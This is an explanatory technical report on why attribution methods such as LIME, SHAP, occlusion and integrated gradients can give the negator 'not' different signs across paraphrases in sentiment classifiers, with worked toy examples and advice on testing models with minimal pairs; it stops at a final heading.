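# Why explanations of sentiment models can give "not" the wrong polarity after a paraphrase

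## What it means for "not" to count as positive or negative

A sentiment classifier is a program that predicts whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. For "The food was great", a working classifier outputs "positive". It bases this label on a score, usually the probability it assigns to the positive class, which might be 0.97 for that sentence and 0.04 for "The food was awful". Some classifiers sort texts into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and compute a score for each.

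Attribution methods try to explain a classifier's score by giving each word a number, its attribution, for how far it pushed that prediction up or down. In "The food was great", the word "great" might get +0.6 and "food" something close to zero. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a well-known method, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple weighted sum of the words to the results. In an example on the method's web page, *LIME*, a classifier gives a message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words lowers the probability to about 0.31, which matches 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12. Reading the weights this way assumes that each word contributes a fixed amount to the prediction, which is hard to maintain for "not".

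A saliency map colours each word of a text by its attribution, and readers need to know what the colours mean. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) uses red for positive numbers and blue for negative ones, but the numbers measure support for a chosen class, which is "very negative" for many of its example sentences. A red "not" in those examples pushed the model towards predicting very negative sentiment. From here on, a positive attribution means a push towards positive sentiment, whatever colours a paper uses.

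Negators such as "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" reverse or weaken what they apply to. A negator's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The plot is not bad, and the music is great", the scope of "not" includes "bad" but not "great". Automatic systems often assume that the scope runs from the negator to the next punctuation mark, according to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). This assumption gives the right scope here, but it would fail without the comma. A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning. For example, "The plot is by no means bad" is a paraphrase of "The plot is not bad".

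### The same word with two signs

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) opens with an example of how attributions for "not" can mislead readers. Its LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word, judged "This movie is not bad." to be positive and a second sentence to be negative. Lecture slides from Duke University, *Explanations for ML Models* (Li and Lee, 2023), give the second sentence as "This movie is not very good". Both judgments are sensible. But when Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on each sentence, "not" received a positive weight in the first and not in the second. The *Anchors* page in the documentation for Alibi, a software library that implements the method, says that LIME treats the word as positive or negative depending on the sentence.

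Both weights can be correct. Removing "not" from the first sentence leaves "This movie is bad", so the word was raising the score. Removing it from the second should raise the score. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that both explanations are accurate near their own sentences, but they object that somebody who has seen only the first would expect "not" to raise the score in the second sentence too, because nothing in the explanation shows which other sentences the weight holds for. They call the region where an explanation applies its coverage, and they ask of this example, "when does 'not' have a positive influence on sentiment?" A list of weights for one sentence is not enough to answer that. They propose a rule instead, which they call an anchor: if "not" and "bad" both occur, the model will predict "positive" with a probability of at least 0.95. The rule makes no prediction when either word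 is missing.

A study in the same paper tested whether people overreach in this way. It asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases and let them answer "I don't know". For a model of who earns more than $50,000 a year, students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89.2% of cases and got 68.3% of those right. Students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in 43.1% of cases and got all of them right. For a model of which prisoners would be rearrested, 98.1% of predictions were correct after one LIME explanation, but only 72.9% were correct after two. None of the tasks involved sentiment, so the evidence on "not" itself is still limited to two sentences and one network. Still, the overconfidence seems real, and there is no obvious reason why it would not extend to "not".

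The example does not show a faulty attribution. Its two sentences mean different things and the model classified them differently, so the sign of "not" may have been right both times. We can call a sign wrong only if we have a standard for which sign is right.

### Three standards for the right sign

People who object to the colour of "not" in a saliency map often do so because they think of it as a negative word. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021), Aithal and Tan counted negators in English reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, consumer goods and scientific papers. Negative reviews had more negators per sentence than positive ones in every dataset, and almost twice as many in three of them. When a sentiment word directly followed the negator, it was mostly a positive one ("not clean", "not convincing"), but many negators had no sentiment word next to them, as in "I will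 not return". Aithal and Tan also ran classifiers on individual sentences from negative reviews. The classifiers labelled 88.6% of the sentences with a negator as negative, compared with 73.1% of all sentences. Potts had already described negation as "persistently negative in the pragmatic sense" in *On the negativity of negation* (2010).

A model trained on reviews will probably learn this association. When Arras, Montavon and colleagues ranked every word in 2,210 test sentences by its attribution towards "very positive", "n't" came second from the bottom, between "wrong" and "forgettable". The reader's instinct that "not" is a negative word is therefore partly right, but this is only a tendency. Aithal and Tan found that in positive reviews, only 44.7% of the sentences with a negator came out negative.

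Another standard is the word's effect on a particular model's output for a particular sentence, regardless of the word's usual polarity. The simplest measure is the deletion effect, which is the model's score for the full sentence minus its score with the negator removed or replaced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 0.80 to "This movie is not bad" and 0.05 to "This movie is bad". The deletion effect of "not" is 0.80 − 0.05 = +0.75. If the same model gives 0.10 to "This movie is not very good" and 0.98 to "This movie is very good", the deletion effect is −0.88. Either sign can be correct, depending on the neighbouring words.

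Arras, Montavon and colleagues saw this pattern in their maps from an LSTM trained on film reviews. The negator counted against the class "very negative" before "waste" or "horrible", and in favour of it before "worth", "funny" or "good". A negator can even count against the class that the network correctly predicts for its sentence. The network correctly classified "do n't waste your money" as very negative, but "n't" counted against that class, presumably because "don't waste" is milder than "waste".

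People's judgments depend on the neighbouring word in much the same way. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected ratings of words and short phrases on a scale from −1 to 1, on which English speakers can notice a difference of about 0.07. Putting "not" before a word lowered the rating for all 45 positive words tested, by an average of 0.959, and raised it for all 14 negative words, by an average of 0.735.

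A linguist might reject both ways of assigning a sign and look instead at the word's job in the sentence. "Not" reverses the polarity of "bad", much as a minus sign reverses the sign of the number after it. On this view, "not" has no polarity of its own, just as a minus sign is neither a positive nor a negative number, so giving it a sign would be a category mistake.

"Not" doesn't work exactly like a minus sign, which would give a negated phrase the exact opposite of the word's rating. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that this fits their data poorly. "Easy", "good" and "better" have similar ratings by themselves, yet "never good" was rated −0.542, "never easy" −0.112 and "never better" +0.666. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) recorded the mouse movements of 78 people as they placed phrases on scales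 such as bad to good. For negated phrases, the cursor first drifted towards the adjective's side, turned towards the opposite side about 0.7 seconds after the adjective appeared, and stopped short of where people put the plain opposite. "Not bad" therefore ends up nearer the middle than "good" does. *Sentiment Analysis* goes further and describes negated negative words as less negative rather than positive. A classifier that gives "This movie is not bad" a score of 0.55 is therefore not obviously wrong. But whether "not" weakens or reverses a word, it has no fixed polarity of its own, since it lowers the rating of "good" and raises that of "bad".

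Here is how the two sentences from *Anchors* fare, assuming a model that handles negation properly:

| Standard | "This movie is not bad" | "This movie is not very good" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual association of "not" | negative | negative |
| Effect on the model's output | positive | negative |
| Job in the sentence | reversal, so no sign | reversal, so no sign |

With "not very good", the association and the effect agree, so hardly anyone will object to a negative "not". This also makes the sentence a poor test of an attribution method, because a method that gave every "not" its usual association, regardless of the sentence, would pass. With "not bad", the association and the effect differ. A reader who judges by association will report a bug when "not" comes out positive, even though the explanation may be accurate, and will accept a negative "not" that may be the real bug.

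### When the sign is wrong

An explanation should be judged against the model's behaviour. In this report, an attribution fails when its sign does not match how the model uses the negator. It does not fail just because its sign surprises the reader. The literature on explanations makes the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and warns that an explanation can persuade people without being faithful.

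Under this definition, a faithful explanation of a bad model looks bad, which people find awkward. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) examined the sentence "it never fails to engage us", which their LSTM misclassified even though it is high praise. They read the saliency map as showing that the network had ignored "never", perhaps because the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed it. An English speaker would expect "never" to be strongly positive there. But if the network did ignore the word, the map was correct to leave it blank instead of marking it as strongly positive. They warn that an odd-looking map can come from a poor explanation method or from an error in the classifier. Their diagnosis of this sentence relies partly on the map itself, so a separate test of the network would be needed to confirm it.

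"How the model uses the negator" is also ambiguous. It can mean the deletion effect or the word's own effect, which is the change in the model's score when the negator is added to an otherwise empty input. A model that has learned from thousands of complaints may well lower its score for "not" alone and raise it for "not" in front of "bad". An attribution that reports the own effect as negative is then accurate, but it would be wrong to present it as the effect of "not" on the score for "This movie is not bad".

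*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test was designed for language models that explain their own answers, but it also applies to sentiment models. An observer told that "not" has a positive weight in "This movie is not bad" should predict a lower score for "This movie is bad", and will be right if the model handles negation. But the same explanation may mislead the observer about "This movie is not very good". The choice of related inputs therefore matters a great deal, and paraphrases are especially useful.

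In a single sentence, the sign of "not" can be compared only with one's expectations. A paraphrase provides another comparison because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Suppose the model rates both "This movie is not bad" and "This movie is by no means bad" as positive, with nearly the same score, but the negator's attribution is positive in the first sentence and negative in the second. The meaning cannot explain this sign change, so the cause must lie in how the model or the attribution method treats the wording. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a related check by Ding and Koehn, input consistency, which measures how stable the word scores remain when the input changes. It is important to compare the model's predictions before the attributions, since a rewording can change the predictions too. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*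 (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes complex language models as often brittle, with different predictions for inputs that mean almost the same.

Even when the classifier gives both sentences the same verdict, a change in the sign of "not" is only a reason to suspect an error. "It's not horrible, just mediocre" and "It's not good, just mediocre" are close to being paraphrases, and a classifier could reasonably call both negative. Yet deleting "not" from the first leaves "horrible" and should lower the score, while deleting it from the second leaves "good" and should raise it. A faithful explanation would therefore give "not" opposite signs in the two sentences. A method that marked every negator as negative would never produce a sign change, but it would still be wrong about "not bad".

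## How each method arrives at a sign for the negator

Most attribution methods combine the negator's own effect with its deletion effect, in proportions that vary by method. Before a negative adjective, the two effects often have opposite signs, so two methods can give "not" opposite signs for the same model.

Some notation makes the mixtures easier to compare. Let n stand for the negator and a for the adjective. The model's score is v(n, a) when both are present, v(n) or v(a) when only one is, and v(∅) when neither is. A negator of several words, such as "by no means", counts as one unit. The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". Zero means that the model is undecided, +1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and −2 to one of 12%. Then:

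own effect of n = v(n) − v(∅)

deletion effect of n = v(n, a) − v(a)

The scores in the examples are invented. Unless otherwise noted, a missing word is deleted without a replacement, and words such as "this", "movie" and "is" do not affect the score.

### Deletion

The deletion effect is an attribution method in its own right, under the names occlusion and leave-one-out. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, define it for any word i as

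attribution of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f is the model's score and x is the text.

Suppose that the model's scores are v(∅) = 0, v(not) = −1, v(bad) = −2 and v(not, bad) = +1. Deletion gives "not" an attribution of 1 − (−2) = +3 and "bad" an attribution of 1 − (−1) = +2. "Bad" is positive because removing it leaves "not" alone, which the model scores lower than "not bad". This correctly describes the effect of removing the word, but the two attributions add up to +5 when the model's score is only +1. Deletion counts the pair's joint effect in full for each word, so it doesn't show how much of the score belongs to each.

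### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the score into parts that do add up. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the words of a text join the input one at a time, in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it joins:

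φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and d is the number of words in the text. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S have joined before i.

With two units there are only two orders. If the negator joins first, the score goes from v(∅) to v(n), which is the own effect. If the adjective joins first, the negator takes the score from v(a) to v(n, a), which is the deletion effect. Each order has a probability of one half, so

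φ(n) = ½ [v(n) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(n, a) − v(a)]

The weights are still one half each in a longer sentence if the other words have no influence, because the adjective is added before the negator in half of all orders.

In "not bad", "not" has an own effect of −1 and a deletion effect of +3, so it gets ½(−1) + ½(3) = +1. "Bad" has an own effect of −2 and a deletion effect of +2, so it gets 0. The two values add up to the model's score of +1. The model still uses "bad", which lowers the score by 2 when it is alone and raises it by 2 next to "not", but these effects cancel in the average.

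"Not good" is a simpler case than "not bad". Let v(good) = +2 and v(not, good) = −1.5, with v(not) still at −1. The own effect of "not" is −1 and its deletion effect is −3.5, so the Shapley value, the average of the two, is −2.25. Because both effects are negative, any weighted average of them would be negative too. In "not bad" the two effects usually have opposite signs, so the Shapley value takes the sign of whichever is larger in magnitude.

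### A paraphrase that changes the sign

Now take "by no means poor" as a paraphrase of "not bad", with these scores: v(by no means) = −2.5, v(poor) = −1 and v(by no means, poor) = +1. The verdict is the same as before, and so is the score behind it. The own effect of the negator is −2.5 and its deletion effect is 1 − (−1) = +2. Its Shapley value is

½(−2.5) + ½(2) = −0.25

and "poor" gets ½(−1) + ½(3.5) = +1.25. On a saliency map, "not" would have the colour for positive, and "by no means" the colour for negative. Yet the model handles both negators properly: removing "by no means" would lower the score by 2. A reader who takes −0.25 to mean that the phrase held the score down, and that the sentence would do better without it, has the direction wrong.

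With v(∅) = 0, the formula rearranges to

φ(n) = ½ [v(n, a) + v(n) − v(a)]

so the negator's value depends on how its score alone compares with the adjective's score alone. The paraphrase changed both. If the score for the whole phrase stays at +1, "by no means bad" gives the negator +0.25, and "not poor" gives it +0.5. Neither substitution is enough to change the sign here. It takes a negator with a more negative score of its own together with a milder adjective.

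None of this violates the conditions that make Shapley values attractive. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up word scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The attributions must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a word's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. The last condition, consistency, compares two models on one input, so it doesn't require a negator to keep its sign when a sentence is reworded. In the example, the own effect fell from −1 to −2.5 and the deletion effect from +3 to +2, so the Shapley value should fall too.

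Many tools would score "by", "no" and "means" separately, and the three Shapley values need not add up to the −0.25 that "by no means" gets as a unit. Deleting "by" alone also leaves "no means poor", which is barely grammatical.

### LIME

LIME fits its weighted sum to the same kinds of incomplete text. In the version that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the copies have random words missing, and the method picks the coefficients β that minimise

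Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − (β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βd zd) ]²

zᵢ is 1 if the copy z still contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance between the copy and the full text grows, so the explanation fits best near the full text. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.

For a negator and an adjective there are four possible copies: both units, either one alone, or nothing. The fitted sum has only one coefficient for the negator, so adding the negator has to change the sum by the same amount whether or not the adjective is there. The model's scores change by the own effect when the adjective is absent and by the deletion effect when it is present. Unless these happen to be equal, the regression has to compromise. Write w₂ for the weight of the full text, w₁ for that of each copy with one unit missing, and w₀ for that of the empty copy. Solving the least-squares problem gives

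β(n) = λ × deletion effect + (1 − λ) × own effect

λ = (1/w₁ + 1/w₀) / (1/w₂ + 2/w₁ + 1/w₀)

The less the empty copy weighs, the closer λ comes to 1.

With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for one missing unit and 0.1 for two, λ = (2 + 10) / (1 + 4 + 10) = 0.8, so the coefficient is 80% deletion effect and 20% own effect. The coefficient for "by no means" is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = +1.1, so the sign changes under SHAP but not under this version of LIME.

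| Method | "not" | "bad" | "by no means" | "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +3 | +2 | +2 | +3.5 |
| Shapley value | +1 | 0 | −0.25 | +1.25 |
| LIME, with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +2.6 |

Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly. These weights are infinite for the full text and the empty text, so 1/w₂ and 1/w₀ in the formula become zero and λ is ½.

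"Bad" and "poor" get positive weights in the LIME row, and this is not because the scores are invented. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, built a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "not" and "bad" the same positive weight and "good" a larger one. These weights describe the rule fairly, since "not" and "bad" play identical parts in it, but they would surprise a reader who expects the colour of "bad" to show what the word means.

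What proportions does LIME use in practice? Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that the weight of a copy depends only on the share t of distinct words missing from it:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν² )

The width ν is 0.25 by default. In a text of two units, this gives a copy lacking one unit a weight of about 0.50 and the empty copy a weight of about 0.0003. LIME draws its copies at random, so how often a copy is drawn matters as much as its weight. It first draws the number of words to drop, from one to all of them with equal probability, and then draws the words. If each copy counted once instead, λ would be 99.9% and LIME would amount to deletion.

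In "This movie is not bad", a copy can lack both "not" and "bad" and still keep three words, so it doesn't count as very distant. For a model that reacts only to those two words, the default width gives a λ of about 0.65. A very large width, which gives every copy nearly the same weight, lowers λ to 0.45. The negator in "by no means poor" changes sign at a λ of 0.56, so in "This movie is by no means poor" it would get about +0.4 with the default width and about −0.5 with the large one, even though the model and sentence are the same.

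In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative influence when the width ν was near 0.1 and a positive one when it was above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. They prove that the coefficients stabilize as the number of copies grows, although long texts and small widths can require an unreasonable number. The standard implementation uses 5,000 copies. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) used 50, the default in the Captum library. With so few copies, the coefficient of a negator whose two effects nearly cancel could change sign between runs.

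### Gradients

A neural network converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that often has several hundred entries. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each of those numbers changes. The cheapest signed attribution multiplies it by the numbers themselves:

gradient times input of i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

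IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

A toy model with one number per word is enough to show where the signs come from. Let n be 1 if the negator is present and 0 if not, and let a be −1 for "bad", +1 for "good" and 0 for no adjective. The score is

f(n, a) = a(1 − 2n) − 0.5n

Without a negator, the score is a. With one, the factor 1 − 2n becomes −1 and reverses the adjective's sign, and the last term subtracts 0.5 for the negator's own effect. For "not bad", n = 1 and a = −1, so the score is +0.5.

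The derivative with respect to n is −2a − 0.5, which is +1.5 at this point. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2n, which is −1. Gradient times input therefore gives "not" 1 × 1.5 = +1.5 and "bad" (−1) × (−1) = +1. "Bad" looks positive because the gradient is taken with "not" present, where a more negative adjective raises the score. Both attributions equal the deletion effects, which are 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 for "not" and 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 for "bad". The attributions sum to 2.5, five times the actual score of 0.5.

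With a baseline of zero for both words, integrated gradients follows the line n = α, a = −α. The derivative for "not" along this line is 2α − 0.5, which rises from −0.5 (the own effect) to +1.5 (the deletion effect). Its average, +0.5, is the attribution of "not". The derivative for "bad" falls from +1 to −1 and averages 0, so the attribution of "bad" is 0. The two attributions sum to +0.5, as completeness requires.

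The toy model also reproduces the scores of the paraphrase "by no means poor" exactly if f(n, a) = a(1 − 4.5n) − 2.5n and a = −1 now stands for "poor". Integrated gradients then assigns the negator −0.25 and gradient times input assigns it +2, so their signs differ in the same way as those of Shapley values and deletion.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for such simple functions, but they can differ for others. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole result to the input of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. In a real network, integrated gradients may therefore weight a negator's own effect and its deletion effect unequally. If the score changes mostly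 early in the path, before the network has enough of both words to combine them, the own effect may dominate.

Gradient times input can fail because it relies on the slope at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although the entire score comes from the input. A classifier that is already certain about "not bad" might be flat in the same way. The probability in particular barely changes near 0 or 1, so it is better to explain the log-odds or the network's raw output.

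Zeros and small attributions can mislead for other reasons too. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gave the same attributions when both features were on and cancelled each other's effects as when both were off. In a real text model, a word's attribution is also a sum over all the entries of its embedding. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, note that positive and negative entries can offset each other, so a word that matters can have a total near zero. Software also approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate it to within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference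 in scores. An attribution of −0.25 is hard to interpret unless the approximation error is smaller than 0.25.

Some gradient maps have no sign. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) defines a word's attribution under *vanilla gradient* as the length of its gradient vector, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never negative. In the toy model, "not" would get 1.5 in "not bad" and 2.5 in "not good", and both numbers measure only how sensitive the score is to the word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the absolute gradient and the signed gradient as two versions of the same saliency method, so readers can't always tell from a method's name whether its map is signed. A bright "not" on an unsigned map is no evidence of polarity, and a paraphrase can't change the word's sign because the map doesn't give it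 one.

### What stands in for a missing word

Everything above assumes that a word can be removed. Deleting "not" from "This movie is not bad" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "bad" leaves "This movie is not", which will be rare in a classifier's training data. Integrated gradients can't delete a word at all, because its path has to start from some vector. Most tools replace the word with a filler, and the choice of filler can determine the sign given to "not".

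A filler with a sentiment of its own can change the sign of the negator's Shapley value, even when the model and the sentence stay the same. Suppose the filler lowers the model's score for "by no means poor" by 0.5 for each missing unit. Then v(∅) = −1, v(by no means) = −3 and v(poor) = −1.5, while the full phrase has nothing missing and keeps its +1. The negator's own effect is now −2, its deletion effect is +2.5, and its Shapley value is +0.25 instead of −0.25.

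*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes how such a bias could arise. A model might treat ungrammatical text as negative, so that it rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive but not "It's a ." Deleting almost any word from a positive sentence would then lower its score and make that word look important, while deleting words from a negative sentence would change its score little.

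Researchers call this problem missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with parts missing. They report that the bias gets worse as more of the input is missing, so it should distort the own effect, which depends on inputs with nearly everything removed, more than the deletion effect, which needs only one gap. Their remedy is a small correction to the model's outputs that makes predictions on incomplete inputs agree better with predictions on complete ones. After the correction, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of brain scans better. The language tests used medical questions, so the benefit for sentiment is uncertain. Removing "not" ought to change the predicted sentiment, and a correction that pulls the prediction back towards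 the original could remove some of that real effect along with the bias.

The attribution for "not" also depends on what fills the adjective's place in the baseline. In the first toy model, suppose the path for "not bad" starts from n = 0 and a = a′, where a′ is the filler's sentiment. Integrated gradients then gives "not" 0.5 − a′. A neutral filler leaves the attribution at +0.5. A filler as positive as "good" makes it −0.5, because "not bad" is now compared with "good", and the score falls from +1 to +0.5. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the baseline with the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input one half, but from (1, 0) it gives everything to the second. They regard each answer as valid for its own baseline.

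Holding the adjective fixed removes this dependence. *Sequential IG*, one of the methods in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), gives each word its own baseline, in which a mask token replaces only that word. By completeness, that word's attribution is the whole difference in score between the input and the baseline. For a negator, this difference is the deletion effect with a mask token as the filler.

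For ordinary integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero vector as the baseline for text. They admit that it corresponds to no valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero comes to represent unimportance. They also advise checking that the baseline's score is close to zero, which means neutral if the score is in log-odds. This check takes one run of the classifier and is necessary before interpreting the sign of "not".

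Researchers disagree about whether to replace a word with the mask token, the symbol that marks hidden words when a language model learns to fill gaps. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) prefers it to zero or average vectors, arguing that it cancels a word's meaning without producing unnatural input. Kim and colleagues reject it for fine-tuned classifiers because the token never occurs during fine-tuning. The answer probably depends on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model trained to predict masked words at every position, so for that model the token does represent missing information. A sentiment classifier fine-tuned on complete reviews either never saw the token in training or saw it only before fine-tuning. Another option is to block the network's attention to a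 word, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does in a model of images and text. This leaves the word's embedding unchanged but excludes it from the computation, so there is no substitute to add its own signal.

Kim and colleagues propose input marginalization, which fills the gap with real words suggested by the language model BERT and averages the classifier's predictions over them, weighted by each word's likelihood under BERT. This method compares "not bad" with a blend of phrases such as "very bad" and "really bad", whereas deleting "not" compares it with "bad" alone. In one of their examples, "bit" counts against the negative prediction in a sentence with "disappointing", because a likelier word such as "very" would have made the sentence harsher. Replacing "bit" with a zero vector did not show this effect. The suggested words can also include negators. For a gap before "great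 fun", BERT gave "not" a likelihood of 0.002, and the classifier's probability for the sentence with "not" was 0.457, compared with 0.979 for the original.

Pham and colleagues found a flaw in the method that affects long negators in particular. If BERT gives the original word a probability p, then a share p of the average is just the original sentence, and the measured effect shrinks to about

(1 − p) × [ f(x) − average f(x with another word) ]

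BERT gave "stepping" in "stepping stone" a probability of 98%, so the word got almost no attribution, even after the classifier's weights were randomised. "Means" is probably just as predictable after "by no", so this method could give it almost no attribution however the classifier uses it.

When a method removes a single word, the evidence doesn't favour replacing it with sampled words over deleting it. Kim and colleagues reported better results with sampling than with zero vectors or an unknown-word token, but their test also used BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues showed that the ranking reverses when the test deletes words instead. They added four measures that avoid both biases, and sampling had no advantage over deletion on any of them. In the most conclusive comparison, they removed the 10% of words with the highest attributions, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy.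 Lower accuracy means that the method found more important words. Accuracy fell to 74.59% with deletion and 76.22% with sampling. LIME was an exception, since BERT's replacements improved it on several of the retraining tests. This may be because LIME removes half the words of a text on average, and deleting that many leaves much worse grammar.

The choice of method changes explanations a good deal. Harbecke and Alt scored the words of film-review sentences using sampled replacements and compared the scores with those from other methods. The average correlation was 0.52 with deletion, 0.47 with an unknown-word token, 0.35 with integrated gradients and 0.02 with gradient times input. These figures cover all words, so the correlations for negators alone could be higher or lower.

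Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two attributions is informative about the model only if both use the same choices, including what replaces a missing feature. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* uses the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a standard length, for integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion. Even a shared replacement may not be enough when comparing paraphrases. Removing "not" inserts one replacement token and removing "by no means" inserts three, so if each one lowers the score by 0.5, the replacements add 0.5 to the Shapley value of "not" and 1.5 to that of "by no means".

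## Testing whether the model itself handles negation

A negative score for "not" in "not bad" can be an accurate explanation of a poor model. Suppose a classifier only adds up fixed word scores, with −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad". It gives "not bad" a score of −3 and classifies it as negative. The own effect of "not" is −1, and its deletion effect is also −1, since −3 − (−2) = −1. Any weighted average of the two is −1 as well, so deletion, Shapley values and LIME all correctly give "not" a score of −1. Switching between these methods won't make the score positive, because the fault is in the model.

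It makes sense to test the model before judging the explanation, using the classifier's scores for a few well-chosen sentences rather than attributions.

### Minimal pairs

The test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, here the negator. "The movie is bad" and "The movie is not bad" make one such pair. Subtracting the model's score for the first sentence from its score for the second gives the deletion effect of "not". Both sentences are ordinary English, so the deleted word doesn't need a replacement.

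The pairs should cover positive adjectives, negative adjectives and negators that don't reverse the adjective's polarity, as in "The movie is good, not gonna lie". The next table shows why by listing the deletion effects for four invented models. All four give "good" a score of +2 and "bad" a score of −2.

| Model | "not good" | "not bad" | "good, not gonna lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores negators | 0 | 0 | 0 |
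| Adds a fixed −2.5 for "not" | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Reverses any adjective near "not" | −3.5 | +3 | −3.5 |
| Reverses only what is in scope | −3.5 | +3 | 0 |

Three of these models would pass a test containing only "not good" sentences. The adding model correctly scores "not good" as negative (2 − 2.5 = −0.5), but only because it adds a negative score for "not", so it gets "not bad" wrong. The last two models differ only in the final column.

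A useful test records, for each pair, both whether the score moved in the right direction and whether the verdict on the negated sentence is correct. A model that scores "horrible" at −4 and "not horrible" at −1 has moved in the right direction but still classifies the negated phrase as negative. Whether that verdict is wrong depends on how people judge the sentence, since they often rate a negated phrase closer to neutral than the plain opposite. The correct labels should therefore come from people who have read the negated sentences, rather than from a rule that flips the old label, which will get some of them wrong.

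The negators need to vary as well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that language models differed greatly in accuracy on the same content depending on whether it was negated with a prefix or with "not". Its questions are about logic, but a sentiment classifier could easily have the same weakness and classify "not bad" correctly but "by no means bad" incorrectly. If the explanation in dispute is for a sentence with "by no means", some of the pairs need to contain that phrase too.

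The adjectives must vary too. "Not bad" is a stock phrase that a model can learn as a unit, so classifying it correctly is weak evidence that the model can handle "not clumsy" or "not tedious". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) takes a related precaution. It uses 350 minimal pairs in each of four languages to find how language models represent negation, and splits them into separate sets for finding the representation, choosing settings and final testing. No predicate occurs in more than one set. Anyone who retrains a classifier or adjusts an explanation method after seeing the first results should also reserve some adjectives for a final test.

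About a hundred pairs of each kind give a rough estimate. If 17 of 100 pairs of one kind fail, the true failure rate could be from 11% to 25%. An average over many pairs doesn't show how the model handles a particular sentence, so the test should also include the sentence whose explanation is in doubt and some close variants. If the model fails on those, a strange sign for the negator may well be accurate, but if it passes, the explanation is the more likely source of the problem.

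### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

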